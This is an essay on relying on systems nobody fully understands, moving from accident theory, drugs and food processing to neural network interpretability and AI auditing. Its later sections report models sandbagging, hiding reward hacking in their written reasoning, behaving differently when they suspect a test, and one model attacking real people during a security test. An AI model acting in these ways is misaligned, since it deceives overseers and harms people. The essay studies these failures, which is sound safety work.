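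A system can also fail when people understand every part of it. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, they produced a brief false signal, as such legs normally do. The programmers had been told that this signal meant the craft had landed, so their software switched off the engines and the craft crashed. The legs, software and engines were each understood and worked as specified, but the designers had not allowed for how the legs and software would affect each other.

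Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow's chart of complex and tightly coupled systems doesn't match the accident record. He puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the riskiest systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rates as less complex, has always been dangerous. They also cite chemical plants as a counterexample, which seems unfair, since he puts those among the riskiest systems too. The chart fits the record poorly partly because it compares systems with very different hazards. Even a complicated bakery, for example, can't poison a town the way a chemical plant can.

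Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they had accidents. Wolf's study avoids both problems by comparing plants with similar hazards and calculating their complexity from their design. But it could test only whether complex plants have more accidents, not whether accidents are inevitable, because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, a system that has had no accidents could still have one later.

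### Four kinds of drug

William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in 1846, when nobody knew how it worked. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that anaesthetics are generally stronger the more easily they dissolve in oil, which suggested that they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Researchers have since found proteins that many anaesthetics act on, but they still can't fully explain how acting on these proteins makes a person unconscious.

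Anaesthesia became much safer even though how anaesthetics work is still not fully understood. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied ten American hospitals from 1948 to 1952 and attributed about one death per 1,560 anaesthetics at least partly to anaesthesia. Recent estimates for rich countries are closer to one in 100,000. Better training, equipment and monitoring probably account for most of the improvement. The anaesthetist also stays with the patient and can usually intervene if breathing stops.

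Delayed harm was harder to trace to its cause. Some patients given halothane, an anaesthetic introduced in 1956, developed liver failure days after their operations. Many had other reasons to be ill, so doctors couldn't tell whether halothane was responsible. In the 1960s, researchers reviewed the records of more than 850,000 operations and still couldn't rule out that halothane caused liver failure in rare cases.

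In the 1940s some American heart patients used a lithium compound in place of table salt, and several died. Psychiatrists later used lithium more safely by measuring its level in patients' blood, although they knew no more about why it worked than the heart patients' doctors had. But kidney damage can take many years to appear, and doctors began reporting it in long-term patients only in the 1970s.

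Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative. Even large overdoses rarely killed anyone, so it seemed very safe. But if a woman took it in early pregnancy, it could stop her baby's limbs from forming, and she would usually not find out until the birth. More than 10,000 children around the world were born with such injuries. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration, who also didn't know how the drug worked, had refused to approve it because she was not satisfied with the evidence that it was safe.

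In 2010, Takumi Ito and colleagues identified the protein that thalidomide binds to. By then, American regulators had approved the drug for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Once doctors knew who was in danger and when, they could prevent birth defects without knowing which protein was involved.

The antibody TGN1412 is often cited as the opposite case, because its developers knew its target. It was designed to activate certain immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received it in its first human trial. Monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times as large for their weight. Within about 90 minutes the men became violently ill as their immune systems overreacted, and several of their organs began to fail. All six survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

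The case is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The developers knew what the antibody would bind to, but not how strongly human cells would respond. Researchers later found that one type of immune cell carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys, so the animal tests could not have shown the danger. The staff also dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone could see the first man's reaction. Waiting a day between men would have protected most of them, even without a better theory. In a later trial, other volunteers tolerated the same antibody at doses starting at a thousandth of the 2006 dose.

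We can't judge from a few famous drugs whether unexplained drugs are more dangerous on average. A fairer test would take explained and unexplained drugs approved in the same years for similar illnesses, and compare the share of each group that regulators later withdrew. Even that would be difficult, because few drugs are unexplained. Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues reported in 2012 that about 7% of approved drugs had no known main target. Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 drugs are unexplained, and that regulators withdraw 4% of the others. If unexplained drugs are equally safe, we would expect about three withdrawals among them. Six would suggest twice the danger, but chance alone would produce six or more about 6% of the time.

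### Manioc and the horses

People have relied on unexplained recipes for much longer than on unexplained drugs. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. They scrape and grate it, wash it to separate the liquid from the solids, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them.

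Boiling alone removes most of the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting. A cook who tried this shortcut would probably conclude that the other steps were a waste of time. But some cyanide would remain, and her family might develop goitre or nerve damage years later. Henrich argues that people avoid this harm by copying the whole procedure faithfully, because an individual would be unlikely to work out what each step is for.

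Faithful copying also preserves steps that do nothing. *Organizing for Reliability* describes an army gun drill in which one soldier stood idle and nobody could explain why, until a First World War veteran saw it and said that the man was "holding the horses". The story may be a legend, but it illustrates how someone who doesn't know what the steps are for can't tell the useless one from the one that removes cyanide. Keeping an idle soldier in the drill wastes very little, but dropping the wrong step could be a disaster.

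Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods for detoxifying it, and cyanide poisoning from it is still a problem in some places. Both ignorance and hunger contribute. During a drought in northern Mozambique in 1981, more than 1,000 people developed konzo, a permanent weakness of the legs. Drought makes the roots more poisonous, and families with nothing else to eat did not wait for them to dry properly.

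### A wheel in the laboratory

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding it better. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, and each person had five tries and could see the previous person's last two settings and the resulting speeds.

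The task is harder than it looks. Moving the weights towards the hub makes the wheel faster because less energy goes into spinning it. An ideal wheel with all its weight at the rim would roll about 29% slower than one with all its weight at the hub. Making the wheel slightly lopsided also helps, because a heavier spoke swinging downwards at the start gives it a push.

The wheels got faster along each chain of participants, but later participants were no better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. Some participants also had to write a theory for the next person. These theories were often wrong or incomplete, and they seemed to discourage the people who received them from trying other ideas. Derex and colleagues concluded that technology can improve without anyone understanding why.

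François Osiurak and colleagues were less convinced. They repeated part of the experiment in Lyon in 2021 and concluded that people's ability to reason about physical objects mattered. Participants who worked on the wheel came to understand it better even when they inherited nothing from others.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in 18 chains. They scored the written theories from 0 to 4, and scores rose by about 0.4 per person over the first four people in a chain. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the prediction test were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues think this test was a poor measure because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

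Their criticism of the test seems fair, but the rising theory scores are weak evidence. Every chain in their experiment passed its theories on, so later participants could have copied parts of the theories they received. People might also write a better theory after stumbling on a fast wheel. And all the participants had learned some physics at school, so it is hard to say that any of the wheels improved without understanding.

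The track stayed the same in both Derex's and Högberg's experiments, but understanding should help most when something changes. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works may succeed only as long as the situation stays the same. A more informative experiment would change the track halfway along the chain, for example by starting the wheel in a different position. The previously best setting might then work badly, and we could see whether people with good theories recovered faster.

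### Maize without the lime

Cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally simmer maize with wood ash or slaked lime, an alkaline mineral. They have good reasons to do this, because it loosens the hulls and makes a dough that holds together. The cooks who developed the method could not have known that it also makes niacin, a vitamin, available to the body.

Europeans brought maize home but not the alkaline treatment. People who ate little else began to get pellagra, which causes rashes, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death. Doctors described it in Spain in the 1730s and later in Italy. In the American South, it caused about three million cases and 100,000 deaths in the first four decades of the twentieth century. New mills there also removed the maize germ, which contains some of the nutrients.

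Many doctors blamed pellagra on an infection or spoiled maize. In 1915, Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service put 11 prisoners, who had volunteered in return for pardons, on a maize-heavy diet, and at least six developed the disease. He showed that a more varied diet prevented it, but he died in 1929 without knowing which substance was missing. Conrad Elvehjem identified it in 1937. As with thalidomide, people could have prevented most of the harm without the full explanation, though poor families often couldn't afford the meat and milk Goldberger recommended.

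### Same conditions, quick results

These cases suggest that people can safely use something they don't understand while conditions stay the same and they can see the results quickly.

| Practice | Had conditions changed? | When did harm show? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | Gradually | Usually within minutes | Became much safer |
| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | New drug | Months later, in the child | More than 10,000 children injured |
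| TGN1412 | First use in humans | Within about 90 minutes, after all six doses | Six men nearly died |
| Manioc in the Amazon | Little | Years later | Mostly safe |
| Manioc in Africa | New place, without the old methods | Hours to years later | Continuing illness in some areas |
| Maize in Europe and the American South | New diets, without the lime | Months later | Widespread pellagra |

Like Perrow's theory, this pattern is easy to fit to a disaster afterwards. Anaesthesia spread to new countries, new drugs and much sicker patients, but we hardly think of these as changes because it mostly went well. To test the pattern properly, we would have to specify in advance which changes ought to matter. The TGN1412 case would pass, since anyone could have said beforehand that the first human dose was risky.

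Manioc in the Amazon is the clearest exception, because people there avoided a harm that takes years to appear. If Henrich is right, they managed this because the recipe had developed over many generations, as families who happened to prepare manioc well were healthier and more likely to be copied. That process is very slow and some families suffer along the way, so it is not much help with a drug that reaches millions of people in four years.

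Carriers are a different kind of partial exception, because their crews adapted to big changes without anyone understanding the whole ship. Rochlin and colleagues describe how crews had to relearn their work when jets and angled decks arrived after the Second World War, which they did mostly by practice at sea. But accidents were common. In 1954, the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 people in accidents, though not all of these involved carriers.

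Things people understand well can also cause delayed harm. Chemists in the 1930s knew that CFCs made useful refrigerants because they were stable, didn't burn and weren't poisonous. Their stability also let them drift up to the ozone layer, where they did damage that nobody had considered. So the delay explains part of the harm in these cases, whether or not people understood what they were using.

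Understanding eventually helped people predict damage that observation alone could have revealed only after it began. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from the chemistry that CFCs would destroy ozone, 11 years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

The British Navy had controlled scurvy with lemon juice since the 1790s, but people didn't know what in the juice mattered, and many thought it was the acid. In the 1860s, the Navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as sour but contain much less vitamin C. Hardly anyone noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop. Some polar explorers on longer journeys got scurvy despite drinking lime juice, and doctors began to doubt that fruit had ever been the cure. In 1918, experiments on animals showed that the preserved lime juice gave almost no protection.

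## How much inspectors can see inside neural networks

AI researchers can measure everything inside a neural network, including every weight, whereas nineteenth-century doctors had no way to measure the vitamin C in lime juice. But the researchers mostly can't say what their measurements mean. Some people expect interpretability research to explain them, and others think much will remain unexplained. They also disagree about whether looking inside a network reveals dangers that ordinary tests miss, or whether a good tester could find the same dangers from outside.

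### Three concepts in two units

Inspectors can't rely on labeling a network's units one by one, because a unit often responds to several concepts and a concept often involves many units. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and a layer has one dimension per unit.

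For example, a layer with two units might have to record whether a text is in French, is a poem and is about food. The two units' values can be plotted as a point on a clock face, where the first gives the distance right of the centre and the second gives the distance above it. French points to 12 o'clock, poetry to 4 and food to 8. If a text has two of these properties, each unit's value is the sum of its values for the two.

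| Text | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| In French | 0 | 1 |
| A poem | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| About food | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| A French poem | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| A French poem about food | 0 | 0 |

An inspector who sees −0.5 on the second unit can't tell whether the text is a poem or is about food. The next layer can, because it uses both units. To test for a concept, it multiplies each unit's value by the value that concept alone would produce on that unit, and adds the results. A French text scores 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. If the layer then sets negative scores to zero, the scores are exactly right, with 1 for French and 0 for the others.

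A French poem scores only 0.5 for French and 0.5 for poetry. A French poem about food scores zero on all three properties, the same as a text with none of them. These mistakes matter little if the properties are rare. If each one independently appears in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of them have more than one, so the network fits in a third concept with only occasional errors.

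A layer with many units can hold far more concepts than it has units, as long as few of them are present at once. Shi and colleagues report that recovering every combination of concepts by simple multiplication and addition requires a number of units nearly proportional to the square of the number of concepts present. With cleverer methods, the number of units needed grows only slightly faster than the number of concepts present. But these results apply when the inspector knows which direction represents which concept, and inspectors of trained networks usually don't.

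A unit can also respond to several concepts without any superposition. A network could represent two concepts as arrows pointing to 12 and 3 o'clock, with one unit for each. If training happened to turn both arrows by 45 degrees, each unit would respond to both concepts, although the concepts would be as separate as before.

### Finding the directions

In the toy case, an inspector could plot the two values for thousands of texts, and nearly all the points away from the centre would lie along three spokes. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for such directions in thousands of dimensions. It is a second, simpler network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds the layer's values for each text by adding up a few of them. Researchers guess what a direction stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can test the guess by strengthening or suppressing that direction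 and seeing how the model's answer changes.

A *transcoder* imitates a layer's calculation by predicting the layer's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, which only describes the layer's values, it uses a few features at a time. Researchers can replace many of the original layers with transcoders and draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

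Anthropic published the best-known early graphs in March 2025. Its summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because changing the step changed the answer in the expected way.

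The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to work out the graph.

### The part nobody can read

A transcoder never copies a layer perfectly, so attribution graphs also include *error nodes*, which contain whatever the transcoders missed and which nobody can interpret. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses two scores to measure how much of a graph avoids them. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that comes from readable nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes only through readable nodes.

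The replacement score is harder to raise than the completeness score. Suppose an answer depends on three successive steps, and at each step 80% of the influence comes from readable nodes. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is only 0.8³, or about 0.51, because nearly half of the influence passes through at least one unreadable node.

*Cross-Layer TopK* lets the transcoders share a budget of active features across layers, so they can use more features in layers where the model is doing more. Over 100 prompts, this produced small but useful gains of 0.04 in the replacement score and 0.008 in the completeness score, compared with giving every layer the same number of active features.

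In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), the rebuilt model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.0014 with error nodes and by 46.96 without them, on a standard scale where zero means identical. At 46.96, the rebuilt model gave almost no probability to words that the original rated as likely. The test used only ten samples, and other transcoders may do much better. The 0.0014 is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the model, because the error nodes supply whatever the rest of the rebuilt model misses.

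A transcoder can also closely reproduce a layer's output and still change the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with a simpler method that keeps only some of the network's own units. On one measure of error in the output, the transcoders did better than one version of the simpler method and worse than another, but putting them into the model changed its predictions much more than either version did. The paper also argues that many transcoder features are really just single units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) similarly argues that a fairly small set of individual units can account for a particular behaviour. If both papers are right, superposition is less of an obstacle than many researchers had assumed, and some of the complex methods developed to get around it may be unnecessary.

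Common tests of these methods can be misleading too. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. A direction that looks meaningful may therefore have little to do with how the network works, so experiments like the one with Texas and California are stronger evidence.

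Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take apart a network's own weights, so inspectors don't have to rely on an imitation of the network. Their algorithm splits each table of weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original. For any input, the model should need only a few of these pieces. To check this, the algorithm searches for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would do the most damage. The researchers found pieces that together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". They also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and its behaviour changed as they intended.

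That model had four layers and 67 million weights. A model with 70 billion weights is about a thousand times larger, and Bushnaq and colleagues say much work remains even to understand small models. Researchers can now explain some behaviours in some detail, but nobody has explained an entire large language model, or shown that a partial explanation includes whatever would matter most for safety.

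### Matrices or subject matter

People who agree that large networks are hard to read disagree about why. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody knew what was going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" (tables of numerical weights) of current AI. Readers have often taken him to mean that the method is at fault, and that people should have looked for a way to build AI they could understand. This reading goes further than the complaint that AI is "grown, not crafted", because it implies that there was a better option.

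A pseudonymous LessWrong writer, 1a3orn, argued in 2023 that any other system that predicted text as well as a language model would probably be just as hard to understand at first. Such a system would have to represent an enormous amount about the world, because people write about almost everything. The matrices of numbers in neural networks may even be the easiest version to study, since researchers can copy them, pause them and read every number, which they can't do with a brain. Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions must also have looked inscrutable before Johannes Kepler found simple laws in them.

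The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument in 2022. A diagram in which rain and a sprinkler both point to a wet pavement seems much clearer than a neural network because it has only three parts and a person has labelled them in English. If a computer learned a diagram with a million parts from raw data, the parts would have no labels, and writing "rain" next to one of them wouldn't make it stand for rain.

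Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, tried to work out what Yudkowsky's alternative would look like. He asked whether programmers would have to write in facts such as "tyres are usually black". That seems hopeless because there are far too many facts, so they would have to write a program that learns them. Such a program could be short and easy to read, but so was the one that trained GPT-3.

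Readers suggested two ways to make AI systems easier to inspect. One was to have a learning program store what it learns in a known format, so that an inspector would know where to look even among a billion entries. The other was to make only the AI's goals readable, on the view that its knowledge of the world can stay messy. Nobody has shown how to do either in a system that performs as well as today's models.

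The toy case is evidence that a network can be hard to read because of how it stores information, and not only because of its subject matter. With the same subject matter but three units instead of two, the layer could have given French, poetry and food a unit each, and anyone could have read it.

Separating the concepts still leaves far too many for an inspector to go through one by one. Anthropic's 2025 graphs, for example, drew on about 30 million features. This difficulty does seem to come from the subject matter.

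But a long list of readable features would be much less opaque than a tangle, because most questions don't require reading all of it. One of 1a3orn's readers imagined a hand-written chatbot with the line "Penguins live in Antarctica" in its code. Nobody could read the whole program, but a programmer could search for "penguins", change "Antarctica" to "Canada", and expect the chatbot to put penguins into poems about Canada. Researchers can make similar edits to neural networks. In 2022, a team edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In later tests, such edits often failed to carry over to related facts, which suggests that the researchers had not found everything the model used.

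The historical record supports 1a3orn's view, though not decisively. Researchers worked on hand-written AI for decades before neural networks overtook it in language, vision and chess, but they were mostly trying to make it perform well. A company that wanted readable AI, and would accept a weaker product to get it, might have built something different.

### Searching for planted secrets

To test whether looking inside a model reveals hidden dangers, researchers need models with dangers they already know about. They can train a model to behave badly in a particular way, then ask people who haven't been told about the behavior to find it.

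In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in its training would reward, even if users wouldn't want it, and not to admit this. Four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

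Access clearly seems to have helped here, but it is less clear that interpretability was responsible for the result. The training data included documents about the scoring programs, so a team could find strong clues by searching the data. An outside inspector would often have neither the data nor the weights.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that was harder because some of the models were harmless. One team of inspectors was given five models. Two did worse on certain tests than they could have, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The other three were harmless but behaved oddly, for example by switching languages. The inspectors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and use *probes*, which are simple formulas for detecting something like deception from a network's internal values.

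The inspectors classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. In this small sample, an accusation was evidence that a model was harmless, with a likelihood ratio of a half for sandbagging. The probes had pointed to sandbagging in one of the sandbagging models, but they had also raised false alarms, so the inspectors didn't know when to trust the results.

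The inspectors then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further. Showing either sandbagging model a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability. But this sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the inspectors still got only two out of five right. A developer who only wanted to remove sandbagging could have used the same method without deciding which models were sandbagging.

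*AuditBench* replaces the human inspectors with an AI agent, which can repeat the search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

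| Audit | What the inspectors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams found the objective |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Messages only | The one team failed |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Messages, transcripts and probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Further training as well | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
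| Sheshadri and colleagues | Messages only | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Messages, plus a helper model that writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% of runs succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Messages, plus one of five tools for looking inside | 46.9% on average for the easiest models, against 40.2% with messages only |

On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the tools for looking inside did slightly worse than messages alone. Even on the easiest models, the best outside tools did better than the inside ones. For example, some models were sceptical about AI regulation when users discussed particular laws. On the easiest of these models, the agent found this in only one of 16 runs with messages alone. It found it in eight runs with sparse autoencoders, which turned up features related to regulation that the agent could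 then ask about, and in 15 runs with each of two outside tools.

The comparison somewhat understates what the inside tools can do, because several of them were applied to the model's activity on just 50 general prompts. Those prompts may not trigger a behaviour that appears only when someone mentions a certain law. In other cases, the tools found evidence that the agent failed to use. One set of models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have made the connection, since the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model available by the end of 2026.

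Real dangers may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on one behaviour may leave unusually clear traces inside a model. But the team that trained the sandbagging models was trying to fool the inspectors, and a fault that arises by accident may not be as well hidden.

### What written reasoning shows

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, but the same opaque network produces it, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the answer.

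In Anthropic's 2025 work, a model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum in one part of its network and working out the last digit in another. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

A model may be able to report only a small part of what goes on inside it. According to a July 2026 paper, as summarized in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing".

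Models can also do more than before without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do the task without it, so it will become less informative if models keep getting better at working without it.

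Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, covers a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

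If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although Google did not use either run for a product and larger runs might turn out differently. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

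Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is still some evidence that the model didn't take one. If a model took shortcuts in 10% of its solutions and never reported one it hadn't taken, a solution with no mention of a shortcut would have had a 1.2% chance of containing one at the start of Google's run and a 3.9% chance by the end, still well below 10%. An admission is much stronger evidence that the model took a shortcut than silence is that it didn't, and developers who punish admissions will get fewer of them.

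A model may also openly state bad reasons for what it does. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An inspector reading the model's reasoning would have seen what it was about to do, but would have got a poor account of why.

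### When a model suspects a test

Behavioural tests assume that a model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. By late 2026, the strongest models often noticed that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

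Suppose a model like this goes through 1,000 tests without doing anything wrong, and in 40 of them it doesn't suspect a test. If it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, inspectors can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of similar situations. If suspicion might change its behaviour, only those 40 tests are a reliable guide to how it acts when it suspects nothing, and they can rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7% with the same confidence. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that once models can recognise tests, a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence that a model is safe.

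The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96%, its suspicions would not distinguish tests from real work, and the tests would be more representative than they seem. That would also be dangerous, because a model that mistakes real people for part of a test may treat them carelessly, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in July.

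Looking inside a model can help here, because it may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its own tests of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings connected awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and complains that Anthropic didn't say how those choices changed. A model that suspects a test might refuse to do something harmful, or just add a note that the scenario looks artificial.

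Researchers can try to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that awareness. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add optional labels to its computer code during tests but not in ordinary use. They found a direction in the network associated with being tested and shifted the model's internal activations the opposite way. The model then wrote code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt made clear that it was being tested. Watching the model only in tests it recognised would not have revealed this behaviour. The researchers could tell that the method had worked because they had trained the model and knew how it behaved in ordinary use. With a commercial model, inspectors would have to judge whether they had suppressed all of its awareness or only the part they knew how to find.

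## Whether neural networks are opaque in the way markets are

Researchers can suppress part of a neural network and run it again to see what changes. Nobody can do this to a market such as the tin trade, but the tin trade has long worked without anyone understanding it. People who compare language models to markets, as Farrell and Shalizi do, might find this somewhat reassuring. How much it should reassure them depends on whether AI also has the things that kept markets working.

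### Five differences

A market consists of people who want things and know things. A warehouse clerk who sees that a customer's order has got wet can phone the customer, and she has a reason to, because she may otherwise lose the business. Hayek's argument for markets relies on people like her. A unit in a neural network multiplies and adds. It can't notice a wrong answer and loses nothing by producing one, which is a reason not to expect networks to match the good record of markets. But people's interests also lead them to cheat, as some sellers of mortgage bonds probably did, and a single unit has no motive to cheat. Networks would lose that advantage if groups of units came to act like agents, as Steinhardt suggests they might.

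Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than markets. An inspector can copy a network, alter one copy and give both the same input. An economist who wonders whether a bank's collapse caused a recession can't rerun the year with the bank still open. The best substitute may be to compare two similar towns, only one of which lost its bank, but the towns will differ in other ways too. The advantage applies only to the network itself, since nobody can rerun a month in the lives of the people who use it.

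People have traded tin for thousands of years, while a new language model may have been in use for a few weeks. If people ask it ten million questions a day, its 70 million answers in the first week are good evidence of how it handles common questions. But they all come from the same week, so they might not reveal a fault that appears only during a bank run. Old markets therefore have the advantage here, though newer ones may not, since AAA mortgage bonds also looked safe until house prices fell.

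Copies of a model can all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI to order supplies, and each firm's system has a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten firms have one on a typical day, and the chance that 30 or more do is less than one in a million. If the firms all use the same model and its errors hit everyone together, all 1,000 have one on the same day, about one day in 100. The average is ten errors a day in both cases, but a firm can borrow supplies from its neighbours only if their systems are still working.

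For this reason, Brunnermeier wants firms to be able to switch easily to a rival model or an older version. Markets have shared failures too, as in 2008, when many lenders had made the same bet on house prices. But traders usually disagree, so some buy when others sell. The fewer models people rely on, the more vulnerable AI is to shared failures compared with markets, although a developer who finds a flaw in a shared model can fix it for everyone.

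Participants in a market adapt to the people who judge them. If a tax office notices that cheats tend to claim round numbers and starts auditing round numbers, cheats will claim amounts like $4,873 instead. A pattern in past data may disappear once a government acts on it, a problem economists call the *Lucas critique*. Their usual remedy is to reason from what people want, since a cheat still wants to pay less tax under the new rule. Brunnermeier argues that this remedy is unavailable for AI agents because nobody can reliably work out their aims from their weights.

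Testing does not change a network with fixed weights, which seems to make it easier to judge than a tax cheat, who can adapt to audits. But the network may recognise that it is being tested. Developers also use one model's test results when they train the next, so a series of models can adapt to tests even if no single model does. For now, networks are easier to judge than tax cheats in some ways and harder in others, and they will become harder to judge if they get better at recognising tests.

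The tin trade's record is not a reason to trust a new model, because that record is due in large part to clerks who phone their customers and traders who disagree. The model has the advantage that inspectors can experiment on it, but this helps only if they do so and can interpret the results.

### Clever employees and hidden actions

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how people might lose control of a society run by AI without any sudden takeover. He starts by noting that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but there is no similar test for whether a message helps Bob decide if he *should* vote for her.

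Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen this gap. For example, a police force might judge its AI systems by how few crimes people report. At first, fewer reports would mean fewer crimes. Later, the systems might find it easier to discourage people from reporting crimes than to prevent them. Officials could notice this and choose a better measure, but Christiano thinks the systems would eventually become too complicated for people to keep doing so. People would then leave the corrections to other AI systems, which would also pursue something easy to measure. He writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". People would get richer for a while, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

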